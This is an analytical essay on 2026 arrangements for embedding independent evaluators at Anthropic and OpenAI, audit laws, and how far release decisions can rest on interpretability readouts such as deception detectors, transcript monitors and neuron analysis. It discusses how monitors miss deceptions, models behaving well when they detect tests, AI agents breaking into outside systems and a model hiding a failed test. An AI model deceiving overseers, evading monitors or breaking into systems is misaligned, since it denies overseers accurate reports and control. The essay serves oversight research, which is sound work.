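Until autumn 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked with model outputs and documents. When the nonprofit METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it saw five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the model's chain of thought. Outsiders rarely had the kind of access an employee has. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) mentions one case, in which Anthropic gave such access to Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research in 2024.

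After AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside systems, both companies promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their offices with roughly the same access as an employee. The first arrangements followed in October and November.

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator gets | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Office space, company hardware and internal systems for six people, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions |
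| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Outputs from saved versions of a model, with transcripts and monitoring records, from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and some researchers, for a team of six over four months | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
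| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks from early December | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The access at Anthropic is broader, but it isn't clear how much METR can do with the model's internals. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, is off limits. Earlier the same day, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead listed "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic can have removed from publications. The difference matters because, without the architecture, METR could use Anthropic's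 own tools to record activations but would struggle to build independent ones or to check that Anthropic's tools work correctly.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), names four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says that assessors can get "model checkpoints" and source code, depending on what each evaluation needs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, but an assessor who only samples its outputs still has black-box access. Of the four, only Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, has an announced task that consists of analysing model internals. It is therefore the best placed to check internal evidence. It plans to publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI, not the public.

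Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes it but objects that none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained to Boise State Public Radio, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

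The developers also choose their evaluators. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

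There has been more progress on publication. Reuters reported that in early October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, though Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms help outsiders judge how complete an audit was, even without seeing the evidence.

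### What the commitments and laws require

None of these arrangements exists because a rule requires auditors to see a model's internals. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and an auditor could assess those practices by reading documents and interviewing staff, without recording any activations.

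The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to a model through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. That wording seems broad enough to cover weights and activations, but the Act doesn't require evaluations to examine them. The Commission would have to decide that it needed them and have people who could interpret them.

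Anyone who relies on an audit law, such as the one in Illinois, should check whether it requires that the auditor have access to the model's internals. If the law leaves access to a contract between the auditor and the developer, the developer may be able to comply without showing anyone the internals.

### Whether internal evidence can change a decision

An auditor with full access might find something alarming in a model's activations. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that this is unlikely to convince enough people to take costly action, such as withdrawing the model. One of the essay's examples is a reporter like the one Christiano and colleagues wanted. The reporter warns that an action would have very bad consequences, probably not by accident, but nobody can understand how, even after an explanation. The essay predicts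 that decision-makers wouldn't respond strongly, even if theory and experiments supported the method extremely well. It predicts the same for a deception probe that fires suspiciously often when the model gets a fake chance to escape. To persuade people, the evidence has to lead at some point to behaviour that many of them can understand.

This claim is about what persuades people rather than what is true, so internal evidence still has several uses. A readout might lead investigators to an input on which the model does something obviously terrible, and they could then show everyone the behaviour. (The search has to be limited, because enough searching might make any model look bad.) If a model has sabotaged some research, internal evidence could support the view that the sabotage was deliberate. Employees who believe a readout can also take precautions that require little effort without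 convincing anyone else. Redwood Research even accepts that a readout of malign reasoning might be enough if the malign parts predict what the model does.

The events of 2026 fit this argument but support it only weakly. The promises to embed evaluators and Anthropic's higher risk rating both followed incidents that people could observe, rather than readings of activations. But no developer had published an equally alarming finding from activations alone, so we don't know how people would have reacted to one.

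One possible reply is that internal evidence can become convincing if independent teams replicate it. Most people can't check a difficult scientific result themselves, but they may accept it when several laboratories get the same answer. Replication has already helped to test readouts. Cooney and colleagues found the apparent error in a deception probe's code by repeating the work, and Lek and colleagues got a worse result than Anthropic when they trained natural language autoencoders on open models.

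Both teams could do this because they had models with published weights. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as publishing the weights of their most advanced models. It listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba as doing so only for less advanced models, and listed no published weights for Anthropic. To replicate a readout from a closed model, two outside teams would need white-box access to the same weights. They could confirm that the weights were the same by comparing fingerprints. OpenAI has instead given each of its four assessors a different task.

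Replication also can't correct a mistake that every team shares. If two teams' reporters were both human simulators, both would be wrong about the perfect fake diamond. In *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025), Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu want certifiers and insurers to rely on standard, repeatable tests of a model's internal mechanisms. They warn of "explanation theater", compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny. A repeatable test can produce such an account every time. Teams should therefore build their methods from different kinds of labels and record their predictions before they compare results.

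This reply would be strongest if there were a long record of readouts that correctly predicted something people could later observe. People act on blood tests they can't explain, because doctors have compared many earlier results with what happened to the patients. A readout method with a similar record might persuade people even about a model that hadn't yet misbehaved. But that record would consist of behaviour, so anyone who gives this reply accepts much of Redwood Research's argument.

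Redwood Research also mentions agreeing on a response beforehand. A developer could sign a contract that obliges it to act if a specified readout crosses a specified threshold. Then no one would have to use the evidence to persuade others during a crisis, though someone would first have to persuade the developer to sign.

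## Deciding how much a release decision may rest on a readout

A contract that ties a release to a readout commits the developer to relying on that readout. How much the developer should rely on it depends on what other checks would catch the failures the readout is meant to detect.

Developers can set out that reasoning in a safety case, the kind of structured argument mentioned in the first section. Engineers in safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A very simple one for the coding model from the first section might go like this:

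1. On the stated coding tasks, the model will get at most one serious deception a year past its overseers.
2. It will do a million tasks a year and try to deceive its overseers in at most 1 in 10,000 of them, which makes at most 100 attempts.
3. The detector misses at most 1 attempt in 100, so at most one gets through.
4. Whenever the detector raises an alarm, somebody acts on it before any harm results.

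The readout supports only step 3. If the model tries to deceive its overseers in 1 task in 100, it will make 10,000 attempts a year, and about 100 will get through even if the detector works as promised. Step 4 may also fail, because overseers who get about 50,000 false alarms a year (at the earlier rate of 1 in 20) might stop reading the alarms. If the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools, steps 2 and 3 need new evidence.

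### Gate, safeguard or lead

In this safety case, the detector is the only safeguard, because nothing else would catch a deception it missed. A readout can also be one safeguard among several, or just a source of leads that people confirm by other means. A developer may describe its readout as one of several safeguards when it is really the only one. A reviewer can check this by removing the readout from the safety case and seeing whether the rest still supports the claim.

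A readout needs by far the most evidence when it is the only gate on release. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, suggested in 2025 that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. By the earlier arithmetic, a detector would have to catch all of about 3,000 independent deceptions to support a miss rate of 0.1%. No deception detector has passed such a test, which would also need correct labels and cases that resemble what the model does when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

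A readout that is one of several safeguards can be allowed a much higher miss rate than one used alone. The developer still has to measure its error rates on the model and tasks in question, and how often it fails on the same cases as the other safeguards.

If a readout only supplies leads, it can be wrong most of the time, provided that checking a lead takes little effort compared with the harm it might prevent. The developer needs a way to confirm leads that doesn't depend on another readout of the same kind. For example, training data explained why Claude answered English prompts in Russian. The developer should also record the leads it couldn't confirm. A safety case can't cite the absence of leads from such a readout as evidence that the model is safe.

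An unreliable readout can still justify delaying a release. Suppose several explanations of a model's activations mention hiding a failed test. The developer could reasonably postpone the release for a week to investigate, even if such explanations are usually wrong, because a week's delay is a small loss. But it couldn't reasonably release the model just because the explanations didn't mention anything like that.

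### When two safeguards miss the same cases

Suppose that the developer adds a language model that reads the transcripts. Out of 1,000 deceptive tasks, the detector misses 100 (10%) and the transcript reader misses 200 (20%). If the failures are independent, the reader also misses 20% of the detector's 100 misses, so 20 tasks (2%) get past both. But if the reader misses every task that the detector misses, 100 tasks (10%) get past both, the same number as with the detector alone.

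These figures assume that either alarm is enough to stop the task. Nanda has proposed a cheaper arrangement, in which probes check everything and a more expensive test runs only when they go off. The task then stops only if both methods detect the deception, so the second test can add misses but cannot reduce them.

| How the failures overlap | Missed if either alarm is enough | Missed if the reader checks only what the detector flags |
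| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 2% | 28% |
| The reader misses everything the detector misses | 10% | 20% |
| They never miss the same task | 0% | 30% |

The arrangement that produces far fewer false alarms may still be the right choice, but a developer who uses it can't claim the 2% figure.

Independence is a strong assumption, because some deceptions are harder to detect than others whatever the method. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 tasks involve a trick that neither safeguard can detect, and that failures on the other 950 are independent. If the detector misses 50 of those 950 and the reader misses 150, both miss about 8. With the first 50, that makes 58 tasks, or 5.8%, nearly three times the figure for full independence. Adding a third safeguard that also missed those first 50 could not bring the total below 5%.

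Safeguards can miss the same problems for several reasons. Their builders may have trained them on the same set of lies that models were instructed to tell. A probe may mostly pick up what the text already shows, so it fails wherever the transcript reader fails. Or the model may behave well whenever it detects signs of a test, which would make every safeguard look better than it is.

The developer can test whether the two safeguards' failures overlap by running both on the same deceptions. If the detector misses 30 out of 300 and their failures are independent, the reader should miss about 6 of those 30. If the reader misses 15, the pair misses 5% of all the deceptions. Even if the reader misses exactly 6, the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the pair misses less than about 4%, because 6 joint failures are too few for a precise estimate.

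Nanda points out that a less accurate method can still be worth having if its errors differ from those of the other methods. If a transcript reader misses 20% of deceptions, adding a detector that independently misses 40% brings the joint miss rate down to 8%. A more accurate detector that misses only 10% would leave the joint rate at 10% if the reader missed all the same cases. This is a good argument for reading activations, since a transcript reader has no access to them. But showing that the errors differ requires testing both methods on the same cases, and few studies of deception detectors report such a test.

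### Keeping the readout out of training

A readout can stop being informative if a developer uses it as a training target, because training may change the reading without changing what the readout was meant to measure. A developer who cites a readout in a safety case should therefore state that it was kept out of training, and list every stage at which anyone used its results.

Selection can cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose a detector has a 10% chance of passing a flawed model, and the developer makes ten versions that all have the flaw. If the detector's mistakes are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one passes. A developer who releases that version can't claim a 10% miss rate for the inspection, so the safety case should include the number of versions that failed.

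In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei compares how he hopes interpretability will be used to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug, then scanning again to follow the treatment. The second scan is informative because the drug acts on the disease and not on the scanner. Similarly, a developer can use a readout to find a fault in the training data, correct the data, then check both the readout and the model's behaviour.

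### Amodei and Nanda on reliability

Amodei's 2025 essay makes the best-known case for giving internal evidence a large role. He wants a "brain scan" that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He expects such scans to become a key part of how developers test and deploy the most capable models. In his view, you can't tell from a model's behaviour whether it is deceptive, just as you can't find out whether somebody is a terrorist by asking them.

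Amodei's optimism came from recent progress. Researchers at Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. They had also begun to trace how features combine. For instance, when a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps produce "Austin". Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5–10 years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

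The same essay contains reasons for caution. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most about 3% of them. He also opposed laws requiring scans, at least for the time being, because it wasn't clear what they should ask companies to do. He worried that AI would advance too quickly for interpretability to be ready in time. The published results from 2026 are still well short of Anthropic's goal. In AuditBench, tools that read internal states helped on average with only one of the four groups of models.

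Nanda predicted in 2025 that no current approach will be highly reliable against far more capable systems. He argues that tools miss some features and misread others, and that progress is hard to measure without ground truth. Models also seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of messy rules and special cases. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he isn't sure. Nobody knows whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90% of a model or 99.99% of it.

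He still recommends using internal evidence, as one layer among several and as a source of hypotheses about strange behaviour that people can then verify in other ways. He also admits that he can't predict what large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research might discover. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda wrote with seven colleagues, reported that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on specific safety problems where experiments can show whether a method helps.

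Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to, and could both turn out to be right, because they have different standards in mind. A scan that found nine out of ten problems would meet Anthropic's goal of detecting most of them and would be a very useful safeguard, but it would miss 100 times as many as Nanda's 99.9% standard allows. A developer who cites Amodei's forecast to justify using a scan as the sole gate therefore needs a more reliable scan than Anthropic's stated goal requires.

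### The claim that neurons are already readable

The most important new argument for optimism is about individual neurons. Researchers had mostly stopped studying neurons one at a time because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. This gave researchers a reason to train additional tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

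Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped make that case himself. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times, it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

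He thinks most of the other apparent mixtures come from neurons that branch out as they learn. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron combined unrelated things.

His main figures come from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audit counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

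The two percentages aren't comparable, as Mowshowitz notes in *I Can See Everything*, his survey of reactions to the essay. The 1.7% was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and was produced with different tools and a different measure. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have just one main meaning. That is still a very large change, though part of it may come from how "one meaning" is defined. Cammarata accepts that his percentages depend on where he sets such thresholds, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

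Later work supports some of it. The companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), one piece of evidence is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its average prediction error by only 2.9%. This is good evidence about ordinary text but weaker evidence about safety, because a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would hardly affect an average.

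Support also comes from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so reading one neuron rarely explains a whole answer.

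Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings. His more important objection, reported by Hindustan Times, is that even if people can understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

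The example is deliberately silly, but the number of possible combinations supports his point. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. An inspector could describe every neuron correctly and still not know what the combinations do.

Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates, as in a crossword, where each solved word limits what the others can be. He thinks this may make a whole network easier to understand than the part responsible for deception alone. He also raises the possibility that this is most of what interpretability needs, but calls it highly speculative. If he is right, inspectors will be able to cover much more of a network than they can now, but they will still need labelled cases to check whether the parts they associate with deception are active when the model deceives and inactive when it doesn't.

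The first safety tests of the neuron approach gave promising but modest results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than trained classifiers. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further. In that test, the auditor could compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model.

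The same study tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and most of them appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who claims to have removed such knowledge should expect an auditor to check whether it is only hidden.

### What each proposal can support now

The table applies the points above to the four kinds of proposal from the first section, using that section's distinction between limits in principle and shortfalls in practice.

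| Proposal | What it assumes | Main obstacle | Best evidence | Role it can bear now | What would change the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception detector | A high score means an attempt to deceive, on this model and these tasks | In practice: too few reliable labels | Hollinsworth and colleagues caught 94% of one model's false denials to business customers at a 2% false alarm rate, but 2% of its denials to free-tier users | One safeguard among several, if the developer has measured its errors on the tasks in question | Very few misses on thousands of independent, reliably labelled deceptions, including some that nobody staged |
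| Reporter | Its answers show what the network knows, even when people can't check them | In principle if trainers choose it only by its score on questions people can answer; otherwise in practice | Activation oracles, its nearest working relatives: 94.3% right on a secret-word task, for the 19.4% of cases where the sampled answers agreed | Source of leads | Correct answers to questions that its trainers couldn't answer but somebody else could |
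| Inspection before release | The search leaves out nothing relevant | In principle for showing absence with readouts that merge different internal states; otherwise in practice | The training data that confirmed why Claude answered in Russian | Source of leads | Repeated discovery of unplanted flaws that the best behavioural tests miss, with few false accusations |
| Formal certificate | The formula rules out the harm, and the world model is accurate | In practice: no accepted formula for intent to deceive, and verifiers can't handle the largest models | Proofs about small image classifiers and one-layer transformers | Sole gate for a narrow property with a clear formula; no role yet for intent to deceive | An accepted formula for deception and a proof about a deployed language model |

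The detector gets a larger role than the inspection because a developer can estimate the detector's error rates. No one has comparable estimates for an inspection meant to find any kind of flaw. Cammarata's results could improve the inspection's coverage, but they don't yet show how often an inspector who reads neurons would miss a flaw that nobody planted.

Given the failure with the free-tier users, developers who haven't tested a detector on their own tasks should treat its alarms only as leads to investigate.

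Of the four, only the certificate can be the sole basis for a release decision today, and only when it doesn't depend on reading the model's beliefs. The earlier example of such a certificate was a proof that the coding model can't alter the test results its overseers receive.

The developer could then replace the rule "release the model only if no intent to deceive is found" with a safety case built on several kinds of evidence. The proof would protect the test results. The detector and the transcript reader would be used to catch false explanations of those results, and the developer would measure how often both miss one on staged cases. Inspecting the activations would suggest further cases to stage, but if the inspection found nothing, the developer would not count that as evidence for release.
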